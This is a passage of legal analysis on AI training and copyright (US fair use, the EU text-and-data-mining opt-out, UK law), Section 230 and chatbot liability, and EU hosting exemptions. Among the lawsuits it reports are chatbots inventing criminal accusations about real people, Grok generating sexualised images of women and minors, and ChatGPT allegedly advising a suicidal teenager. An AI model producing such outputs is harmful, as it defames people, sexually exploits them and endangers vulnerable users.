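Suppose a developer trains a model on ten thousand romance novels, and its users then publish a hundred thousand new ones. None of the new books copies a sentence from an old one, but readers have limited time and money, so the existing authors sell less. Alsup would not count that loss against the developer. He compared such a complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books, and said copyright does not protect authors from such competition.

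Chhabria thought the comparison was poor, because a single person can use a model to produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. He called this harm market dilution and expected it to decide many cases. His theory fits section 107, which refers to the effect of the use on the market without limiting it to the sale of copies. But the harm is hard to prove for any one author. A model trained on 9,999 of the novels would compete just as strongly with the missing one, so the harm comes almost entirely from copying the whole collection rather than any particular book.

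Both judges rejected the authors' argument that they had lost the fees developers would have paid for permission to train. They reasoned roughly that anyone who relies on fair use has avoided paying for a licence, so if courts counted that fee as harm, the market factor would favour the owner every time. The argument may become harder to reject as more developers buy licences, and the UK Government reports that the licensing market is growing.

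In February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that ROSS's copying harmed both Thomson Reuters' legal research business and its ability to sell its data for AI training. According to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, this was the first US ruling to reach a conclusion on fair use and AI training data. Earlier in the case, in 2023, Bibas had left the question of market harm to a jury. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that he changed his mind because ROSS had produced too little evidence that it was not building a substitute, or that there was no potential market for training data.

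### The first appeal

ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' plain-language questions with passages from judicial opinions. To train it, ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages, graded by how well they answered it. The memo writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. A headnote is an editor's short summary of a point of law in an opinion. Judge Bibas found the copying of 2,243 headnotes beyond reasonable dispute.

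On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld his ruling. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. ROSS had advertised its product against Westlaw, hoping to replace it, and some law firms had switched.

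ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote, because the headnotes served only to train the system. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court reasoned that Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law and ROSS used them to build a product that does the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS also relied on older software cases in which courts had allowed copying needed to make programs work together. But ROSS could have written its questions from the ten million free judicial opinions it already had, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

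The ruling's implications for the dispute over licence fees are less clear. Mills reports that training is not fair use if a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. Brinsa attributes the finding of market harm to the substitute that ROSS was building, and the court, in summarising its decision, mentions direct competition and similar purpose but not licensing. Brinsa's narrower reading seems safer.

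ROSS's system only returned existing text and was not a generative model. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) also points out that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that ROSS competed more directly with the company it copied from. A developer of a general chatbot can distinguish the case on all these grounds. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect parties to test the ruling's reasoning in pending AI litigation almost immediately.

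In April 2026 the same appeals court held that UpCodes, a website that republished privately written building standards in full, had probably made fair use of them, because local building codes had adopted the standards as law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that UpCodes had a distinct purpose, telling people what the law is, and that the publisher had not proved that the site took its customers. ROSS, by contrast, lost even though it showed its users no copied text.

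### The European opt-out

The EU adopted its directive on copyright in the digital single market in April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that few people outside the field used. The directive names an activity, text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations (Szpunar, 2026, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*).

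Training fits this definition quite well, because the developer uses software to analyse text and extract patterns from it. The main objection concerns purpose, since a researcher who mines medical journals wants facts about a disease, while a generative model can use what it extracts to produce articles that compete with the originals. But the definition does not limit how the miner may use the information, and the EU AI Act of 2024 later assumed that Article 4 applies to general-purpose models.

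Under Article 4, owners can reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner", such as by "machine-readable means" for material online. The best-known method is robots.txt, a small file in which a website's operator lists the crawlers that may not visit its pages. It suits a newspaper with its own website, but a novelist has no control over the robots.txt file of a site that hosts a copy of her book, and a photographer depends on how an agency configures its site.

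In 2021 the non-profit LAION was building a free dataset of more than five billion links to images, each with a description. Its software downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, from a picture agency's site to check that the image matched its description. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading, but in ordinary English. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the German version of Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which does not let rightholders opt out. The court added that terms in ordinary language might well count as machine-readable, since AI systems could understand them.

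In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION but differed on the opt-out. It held that Article 4 protected LAION too, because the software of 2021 could not reliably process a reservation in ordinary language. The court allowed a further appeal. On this reading, the same sentence on a website might have had no effect in 2021 but be a valid opt-out now, because crawlers can use language models to read it. "Machine-readable" is a technology-neutral phrase in a fairly specific rule, and its meaning changes as machines improve.

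In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Bartłomiej Biga (2026) prefers an opt-out to compulsory licensing but argues that the opt-out needs standard machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for their validity. Rights holders want much the same clarity for opposite reasons. Industry may provide some of it. In *EuGH-Gutachten*, Cornelißen (2026) mentions a shared robots.txt signal against AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect.

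### Memorised songs and a dolphin story

Article 4 offers less protection if a model has memorised a work. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced largely intact in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court inferred that the models had memorised the lyrics and held that their parameters contained copies, even though the words existed there only as numbers spread through a network. The court accepted that Article 4 can cover copying to prepare training material, but held that it does not cover copies that remain in the model, because these go beyond analysis and harm the owner's ability to exploit the work. It also held OpenAI, not the user who typed the request, responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal.

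The EU's highest court has yet to rule on how copyright exceptions apply to AI training. Its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*, began with a Hungarian news site's report that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer described a special pool, with dimensions, that the article had not mentioned. The site's publisher sued under a separate EU right that protects press publishers against online use of their publications, and alleged that Google had also used its articles for training.

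The court heard the case in its Grand Chamber, its larger panel for important disputes, on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represents Google. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November. He considered the training questions hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles, and advised the court not to answer them, but he also gave his own answers. In his view, Article 4 generally permits training, and the international test that limits copyright exceptions, which forbids unreasonable prejudice to owners, does not require a narrower reading.

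According to Cornelißen's summary, he attached two conditions. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, or bypass technical protection, and they must respect valid opt-outs. A robots.txt file counts as a valid opt-out, and terms of use may also count if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. The condition on sources would lead to much the same result as Alsup's ruling on the pirated library, although the condition comes from the words "lawfully accessible" and Alsup's ruling from an open-ended legal standard.

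Szpunar gave most weight to the chatbot's answers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of its press release, describes two ways in which a chatbot that fetches an article may infringe the press publisher's right. It may access the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or its answer may reuse the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts does not infringe the right. The dolphin summary probably did not infringe under this test, and Rijo reports that Szpunar thought the same.

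The opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun deliberating. Szpunar also warned that he was sometimes giving "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical matters. If the court follows his advice and declines to answer the training questions, Europe will still have no binding ruling on Article 4 and generative models.

### The British exception and Getty Images

The UK added section 29A to its 1988 copyright act in 2014 so that researchers could, for example, run software over thousands of journal articles without asking each publisher. The exception applies only to non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain on protected works therefore needs licences, unless another exception applies.

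The leading AI case barely addressed this rule. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It kept its claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing and dealing in an "article" that is an "infringing copy". In November 2025 the High Court accepted that an article can be intangible, which is the always-speaking reading described earlier. Getty still lost this claim because the judge held that an infringing copy must at some point contain a copy of the work. The parameters of Stable Diffusion never stored Getty's pictures, although training had exposed the model to them.

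The Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about song lyrics one week later. The evidence explains part of the difference, since ChatGPT had produced the lyrics on request, whereas the High Court proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion stored no images. The judges also disagreed about what a copy is, and in Munich it was enough that a simple prompt could reproduce the work. In December 2025 the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

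After that ruling, a developer that trains a model in Britain needs permission, but one that trains the same model abroad can offer it to British customers without infringing, at least if the model stores no copies. Neither British artists nor British AI companies gain much from this.

The government had hoped to solve the problem through legislation. Its consultation offered four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, allow data mining with no opt-out, or allow it with an opt-out and transparency duties. The government preferred the last, which resembles Article 4, but most respondents rejected it. Creative businesses thought an opt-out would be impractical, and some AI companies and researchers thought it would still leave Britain with stricter rules than other countries. The March 2026 report states that a broad exception with an opt-out "is no longer the government's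 preferred way forward" and names no replacement. The government will gather evidence, watch foreign litigation and leave the licensing market alone for now. It acknowledges that most training will probably take place in the countries with the most permissive rules.

### Which design answered better

Courts would judge ROSS's conduct differently under each design. Under section 29A, ROSS would have lost at once because its product was commercial. Under Article 4, a court would ask whether ROSS had lawful access to Westlaw and whether Thomson Reuters had reserved its rights. ROSS might have failed there too, since Brinsa reports that one employee had posed as a solo practitioner when asking about an account. But a rival with a proper subscription could have copied every headnote to put Westlaw out of business if Thomson Reuters had not reserved its rights. Fair use let the American courts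 treat such competition as decisive, but they took years to do so. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, ROSS closed in 2021, and the appeal ended in 2026.

The first Hamburg decision under the European rule came five months before Bibas's, although it concerned a dataset and not a trained model. The European rule has also been interpreted more consistently. The Hamburg appeal court, the Munich court and Szpunar all accept that Article 4 can cover copying for commercial AI training, though they disagree about its limits. American judges have not yet agreed on what counts as market harm, which Chhabria considered the most important factor. The British rule is the clearest on training in Britain, but developers can avoid it by training elsewhere.

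### Results on the four tests

All three laws are broad enough to cover the copying done in training. Section 107 covers any use, and the terms "computational analysis" and "data mining" are both wide enough to include training. The difficulty is with the trained model, because British and German law both depend on the word "copy", and courts in the two countries have read it in ways that are hard to reconcile.

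Article 4 is more predictable than fair use. A developer relying on it can check for lawful access and opt-outs before it starts, even if it has to guess how a court will treat unusual reservations. An American developer can be fairly confident only that pirated sources are dangerous and that training a direct substitute for the copied work is risky. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers included claims about circumventing technical protection when they sued Anthropic in October 2026, so how developers obtain their data may remain easier to challenge than the training itself.

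Fair use arguably fits its purpose best, because it lets courts weigh the value of the new product against the damage to the old one. Its weakness is that the copyright owner must be able to afford a lawsuit. Article 4 serves the EU's aim of making data mining lawful for businesses, but it gives writers whose books are widely copied little practical control. Section 29A still works for the researchers it was meant for, and it was never intended to settle the terms of commercial AI.

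American courts have applied section 107 as written. The EU left Article 4 unchanged and put supporting duties for model developers in the AI Act. Only the UK, which has the narrowest exception of the three, proposed rewriting it, and the government has since withdrawn its preferred version.

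## Section 230 and content written by AI

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, usually protects websites from liability for what their users post. If a reader's letter falsely calls a builder a thief, the builder can sue the reader and any newspaper that prints the letter, but usually not a website that hosts it. Courts have not settled how far Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers.

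### The three elements

The operative sentence in the U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* forbids courts to treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". A defendant that relies on it must show three things:

- It provides or uses an interactive computer service.
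- The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information.
- Another information content provider supplied the information.

Chatbot developers easily satisfy the first element, since the definition covers any service that gives multiple users access to a server. Whether they satisfy the second depends on the kind of claim. Courts look at the duty the defendant allegedly broke, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Section 230 bars the claim if that duty would require the defendant to monitor other people's content. A defamation claim always treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, but a claim that a product's design is dangerous may not.

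Most of the argument about AI concerns the third element. The statute defines an information content provider as a person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" on the internet. Because of the words "in part", two parties can be providers of the same sentence. A service that helped create it cannot treat it as information from another provider, even if a user did most of the work.

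Congress passed Section 230 in response to court decisions about early online services. Under those decisions, a service that voluntarily removed some offensive posts could become liable for the ones it missed, which gave it a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 removed that reason, but it does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it does not protect AI developers from copyright claims over training.

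### Material contribution

Every website at least arranges its users' posts on a page. If that counted as "development", Section 230 would protect none of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, addressed this problem in a 2008 case about Roommates.com, which matched people looking for somewhere to live. The site made users pick from its menus to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and it used the answers to filter listings. Housing groups argued that this broke anti-discrimination law.

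In the Roommates.com case, the court held that a service develops content, and loses Section 230 immunity for it, if the service contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had written the questions and required users to answer them, so it was partly responsible for the resulting profiles. It kept its immunity for an open comment box in which users wrote whatever they liked.

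One of the court's examples applies well to chatbots. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps immunity, but loses it by deleting "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork", because the deletion makes an innocent message libelous.

Courts do not apply the test uniformly. In 2025 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, refused to shield EZ Lynk, whose system let drivers install software that defeats emission controls. Other companies wrote the software, but the government alleged that EZ Lynk had recruited and collaborated with them. In a blog post, *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, law professor Eric Goldman objects that all app stores work with their developers to make apps compatible. Goldman favours a broad shield, but his objection is fair, and a similar one would arise for any company that lets others build on its model.

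### Four answers about a roofer

In a hypothetical case, a jury acquits Martin Hale, a roofer in Tucson, of fraud, and a local newspaper accurately reports the acquittal online. A rival's blog falsely claims that Hale set fire to a customer's house. A homeowner asks a chatbot whether to hire him, and the chatbot searches the web before answering.

If a chatbot quotes the blog's false sentence about the fire word for word, Section 230 probably applies because the blogger supplied the statement, as it can when websites republish text unaltered. It may not cover anything the chatbot adds. Eric Goldman's blog describes a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Missouri refused to shield a state senator who had reposted a false accusation with a comment attached, because the comment was the senator's own. A chatbot that introduced the quotation with "reliable reports confirm that" would have a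 similar problem.

The chatbot may instead return a ranked list of links. This is ordinary search, and in October 2025 an Illinois judge held that Google was not the publisher of the articles its search engine had found about the plaintiff. But the company produces the ranking, and courts disagree about how much that matters. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "blackout challenge" video to a child. The court suggested that Section 230 might cover a video the child had searched for, which would favour a chatbot that supplies links on request.

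Suppose the chatbot summarises the newspaper's report and states that the jury convicted Hale, which the newspaper never published. This error is equivalent to deleting the "not" in the Roommates.com example, so the developer should lose Section 230 immunity even though nobody at the company intended the change.

A faithful summary of the blog is harder to classify because the wording is new but the accusation of arson is the blogger's. The developer keeps its Section 230 immunity if the test is who made the statement unlawful, but loses it if every newly composed sentence counts as the developer's creation. Under the second test, having chatbots quote sources at length would reduce developers' risk of defamation claims but increase their risk of copyright claims.

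In the last case, the chatbot accuses Hale of an assault that no source mentions, and the homeowner only asked a question. The third element fails because the statute requires another "person or entity" to have provided the information, and a model is neither. The developer has a better argument if the homeowner asked for the accusation, for instance by telling the chatbot to write a post calling Hale a violent criminal. The homeowner is then plainly a provider of the statement, and the developer can compare its chatbot to the open comment box.

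### Rulings on moderation and advertising tools

The first rulings on generative models and Section 230 concerned tools that social media companies run alongside their users' posts. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in northern California held that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate content. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the judge found no authority that using AI forfeits the protection. The ruling seems right, because a moderation tool determines what happens to a post without writing any of it.

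Section 230 may not protect a platform from claims over its advertising tools. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, sued Meta over Facebook advertisements that used his likeness to promote investment frauds. In 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, accepting that Meta could lose that protection by optimising an advertisement's appearance to attract more engagement.

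In *Bouck v. Meta*, Judge Richard Seeborg went further, refusing in March 2026 to dismiss the claims against Meta under Section 230. The plaintiffs had lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images around an advertiser's message. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's reasoning that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

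On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about the same kind of fraud. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and he held that Section 230 protects spreading other people's content. The two rulings distinguish distributing content from writing it about as clearly as any court has.

Goldman suggests that on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 doesn't protect anything new that a model produces. The facts do not require so broad a reading. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had generated some of the false statements that deceived them, which would count as a material contribution under the Roommates.com test. Judge Seeborg also assumed the allegations were true, because he was deciding only whether the case could continue.

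Meta also argued that it could not have known about the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. Judge Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman complains that Seeborg moved too quickly past the question of when a company knows what its software has processed. That question will matter in any claim that depends on the defendant's state of mind.

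The Bouck plaintiffs still lost in June 2026. They had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta had made the false statements that led them to buy shares. But that argument made theirs in substance a securities fraud case, and a 1998 federal statute bars such class actions under state law.

### Defamation by chatbot

The best-known American rulings on false statements by chatbots do not interpret Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the answer was false and that it had warned users about errors in its terms. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds. The court found that the journalist had not believed the accusation, that a reasonable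 reader who had seen the warnings would not have taken it as fact, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his lawsuit against Google. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including a fictitious criminal record and accusations that he committed rape and took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says he had complained publicly about earlier falsehoods since 2023 and had written to Google twice in the summer of 2025.

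Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage, had not identified who received the statements, and had not alleged actual malice. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory.

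On 24 July 2026 the judge rejected all three arguments in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Adams distinguished Walters's case because that court had ruled after both sides exchanged evidence, whereas a Delaware complaint survives if success is merely conceivable. That standard helped Starbuck a great deal. He alleged, for example, that Google's AI had told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that someone had deliberately engineered its bias. A chatbot's account of its own history and design is poor evidence, but Adams would not rule it out before the parties had investigated. Starbuck must still prove that the responsible people at Google had the required knowledge and that other people received the statements.

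Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 either when parents sued over its Character.AI chatbots, Fortune (2025) reported. The companies may expect to lose the argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* offers another explanation, that they prefer to leave the question undecided. A developer would like courts to treat its output both as protected speech and as information from others, and it might lose both protections in a test case.

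OpenAI has since been less cautious. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, it pleaded Section 230 in its November 2025 answer to *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. Raising a defence in an answer only keeps it available, and the judge does not have to rule on it at that stage.

### The Grok suits

The first direct ruling may come from a lawsuit over AI-generated images. In January 2026 a South Carolina woman posted a clothed photograph of herself on X. Hendrix (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI had built into X, altered the picture to show her in a bikini and posted the result publicly. She now leads a proposed class action in California. Three Tennessee teenagers have also sued there, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit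 over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identified their case as a possible test of Section 230. According to The Verge, the writer Ashley St. Clair argues in a suit that began in New York that what Grok generates is "xAI's own creation".

If somebody made such a picture with another company's software and uploaded it, X would be hosting a user's content. With Grok, the user supplies the photograph and the request, but the model draws the body. The model adds the unlawful part of the image, so xAI seems to have contributed materially to it even though the user asked for it. Section 230 also has an exception for federal criminal law, so it would not stop a federal prosecution over images of children.

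The rulings of summer 2026 did not decide this question. *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a New York judge refused to pause one case's transfer to Texas. On 30 July a California judge let the women suing xAI there remain anonymous (Kim, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, 2026). In September a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's new ban on AI "nudification" tools while xAI challenges it, but Gizmodo reports that he left the constitutional questions for later.

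### Should the shield cover any AI output?

Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, wrote Section 230 with the Democrat Ron Wyden. Reason quotes him as saying that a service is protected only if it did not contribute to creating the content, and that if ChatGPT did create it, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Wyden, now a senator, told Gizmodo much the same about chatbots. Judges give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after passing it, but the statute's text supports Cox and Wyden's view, at least for invented statements.

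Those who want some coverage can also point to the statute's definition of an interactive computer service, which includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "reorganize, or translate" it. Congress evidently expected protected services to do more than store posts, and a summary is a kind of digest. But the definition concerns only the first element, and a service that digests content still has to show that the information came from someone else. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond digesting and so falls outside the protection, but the Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

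Another argument for Section 230 immunity is that a model only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal answers that this argument should fail if the false claim did not exist before the chatbot made it, and cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before. Human writers can still be liable for libel even though they reuse existing words.

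Courts have long favoured defendants in doubtful Section 230 cases. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* describes research by Louis Shaheen, a practising lawyer, who found that courts consistently presumed they should resolve cases "in favor of immunity". That presumption would help a developer whose chatbot accurately summarised a libellous article, but it may be weakening. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that courts have recently been more reluctant to apply the immunity at the start of AI cases.

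A categorical rule would be easier to apply, but it would treat a chatbot that links to a newspaper more harshly than a search engine that does the same. Asking who supplied the unlawful part of an answer avoids this disparity and stays closer to the statute, but a court may have to go through the answer sentence by sentence.

### Product liability and negligence

Even when Section 230 does not apply, a plaintiff still needs a valid claim, usually defamation for false statements and product liability or negligence for physical harm. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product was unreasonably dangerous as built. In California, a plaintiff can prove this by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the maker told users. A negligence claim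 depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

Plaintiffs have used product liability claims to get around Section 230. Those suing social networks blame their injuries on design choices, such as features that encourage compulsive use, because a claim about other users' posts would fail. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot's own words may not need this workaround, but product liability law fits some of the harms better than defamation law does, because a chatbot can endanger a teenager without saying anything false about him.

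Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in Florida after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become absorbed in conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* notes that she declined to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might protect. The companies later settled Garcia's suit and similar ones in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. As a result, no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

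Adam Raine died in April 2025 at 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him advice about suicide and that OpenAI rushed the model to market, as Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

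The questions of causation and design would be just as hard without Section 230. A developer cannot remove a faulty answer the way a carmaker removes a faulty bolt, so the plaintiffs have to identify a safer system the company could have built, such as one that ends a dangerous conversation. State governments have also turned to consumer protection law. Florida's attorney general, for instance, is suing OpenAI under the state's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices.

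### No immediate appeal

A company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 must now usually wait until the case ends to appeal. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes Silicon Valley, decided this on 10 August 2026 in *California v. Meta*. The case arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harm young people. The trial judge had dismissed some claims under Section 230 and let others continue, and Meta appealed immediately.

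American courts normally allow one appeal, after final judgment. An early ruling qualifies for immediate appeal as of right only if it conclusively decides an important question separate from the merits, and an appeal after trial would come too late to protect the right at stake. The last condition matters most. Immunity from suit gives a party the right to avoid a trial, which a later appeal cannot restore, while a defence to liability protects the party only from being held liable.

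Meta relied on Section 230's statement that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. The court read this as a rule about which law prevails, and noted that Congress had called the amendment that added it a minor modification. It concluded that Section 230 provides a defence to liability, as the Tenth Circuit had in 2016. A defendant can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but Meta had tried that before without success.

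Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, arguing that services large and small will have to fight longer to end suits over their users' speech. Mike Masnick of Techdirt goes further, calling early dismissal the whole point of Section 230's protection. The court's reading of the text is persuasive, but the practical complaint is a good one, since a small forum that cannot pay for a trial may settle a weak claim. However, trial judges can still dismiss such claims at the outset, and the ruling affects only the claims they let through.

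The decision also means that if a judge in California rejects a Section 230 defence for a chatbot, AI developers may wait years for the Ninth Circuit to consider the issue. A settlement would prevent the court from considering it at all.

### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. The bill would have removed immunity from claims where the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by the service. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

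The bill would have been too broad because it named a technology instead of basing protection on who wrote the unlawful content. Its wording covered much more than content that chatbots made up. For example, a social network that used a language model to translate users' posts could have lost its protection for posts it had translated accurately.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let the federal government, states and injured individuals sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and similar faults. Plaintiffs would no longer have to persuade each court that software is a product. Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026, and it will lapse too unless it passes before the session ends in early January 2027.

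Neither bill would make companies liable for everything their models produce. Brannon and Holmes (2024) point out in *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service overview, that if Congress repealed the statute's immunity, the First Amendment would probably still block some claims, though fewer than the immunity does now.

### Results on the four tests

Section 230's text covers chatbots as services, along with the links and quotations they pass on. It almost certainly does not cover accusations that a model invents. A Munich court has taken a similar view of Google's AI search summaries under German law. It is unclear whether Section 230 covers faithful summaries or images made at a user's request.

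A company can predict the outcome fairly well at both ends of that range. For cases in the middle, there are a few trial court rulings, mostly on advertising, and no appellate decision on chatbot output. Defendants have added to the uncertainty by not raising Section 230 as a defence.

Section 230 fits its purpose well where courts apply the material contribution test. Congress wanted services to moderate other people's posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed, and *Ryan* preserves that protection for a service that moderates with AI. A developer whose own model makes up a crime does not face the problem Congress was solving. The older aim of letting online services grow free of regulation favors immunity for the developer, but it never extended to what the services themselves wrote.

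Members of Congress have proposed amendments since 2023, but none has passed. For statements that a model invents, an amendment would mostly confirm what the definition of an information content provider already implies. It would help more in cases where a user, a website and a model each contribute to the same sentence, if it specified who is responsible.

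## European hosting exemptions and AI-generated answers

European law also protects websites from liability for what their users post, but unlike Section 230, it stops protecting a site that learns of illegal material and leaves it up. The EU adopted this rule in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and moved it almost unchanged into the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022.

### Three kinds of service

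The directive exempted three kinds of service, and the exemptions now appear in Articles 4 to 6 of the DSA. A conduit, such as a broadband provider, carries information through a network. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery. A host, such as a video site or a social network, stores information. The exemptions cover information "provided by a recipient of the service", which in practice usually means a user.

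A chatbot developer cannot easily claim to be a conduit or a cache, because neither may modify the information it passes on, and a chatbot modifies a web page when it summarises it. The remaining exemption is for hosting. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for stored material if it does not actually know that the material is illegal and, once it knows, quickly removes it or blocks access. A host facing a claim for damages also loses the exemption if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent.

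The EU Court of Justice added a test based on the host's role. In *Google France* (2010), Louis Vuitton and other trade mark owners complained that Google let advertisers buy their marks as search keywords. The court held that Google could rely on the exemption only if its role was "merely technical, automatic and passive". Charging for the advertisements did not make Google active, but helping to draft them might. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court held that eBay would lose the exemption for offers it had promoted or helped sellers present more effectively.

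An AI answer is technical and automatic, but it is hard to call the company that generates it passive. Suppose a user uploads a letter that libels her neighbour and asks a chatbot to comment on it. The developer stores the letter at her request and is probably its host. The developer is less likely to count as the host of the reply, because its own model composed it. If she then posts the reply on a forum, the forum is hosting something she provided and keeps its exemption until it learns that the post is illegal.

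### Google and the Munich publisher

The Munich Regional Court ruled on AI answers and the hosting exemption on 28 May 2026. When people typed the name of a Munich publishing house into Google, it suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". Above the results for that search, Google showed an AI Overview, a summary that a generative model writes from web pages.

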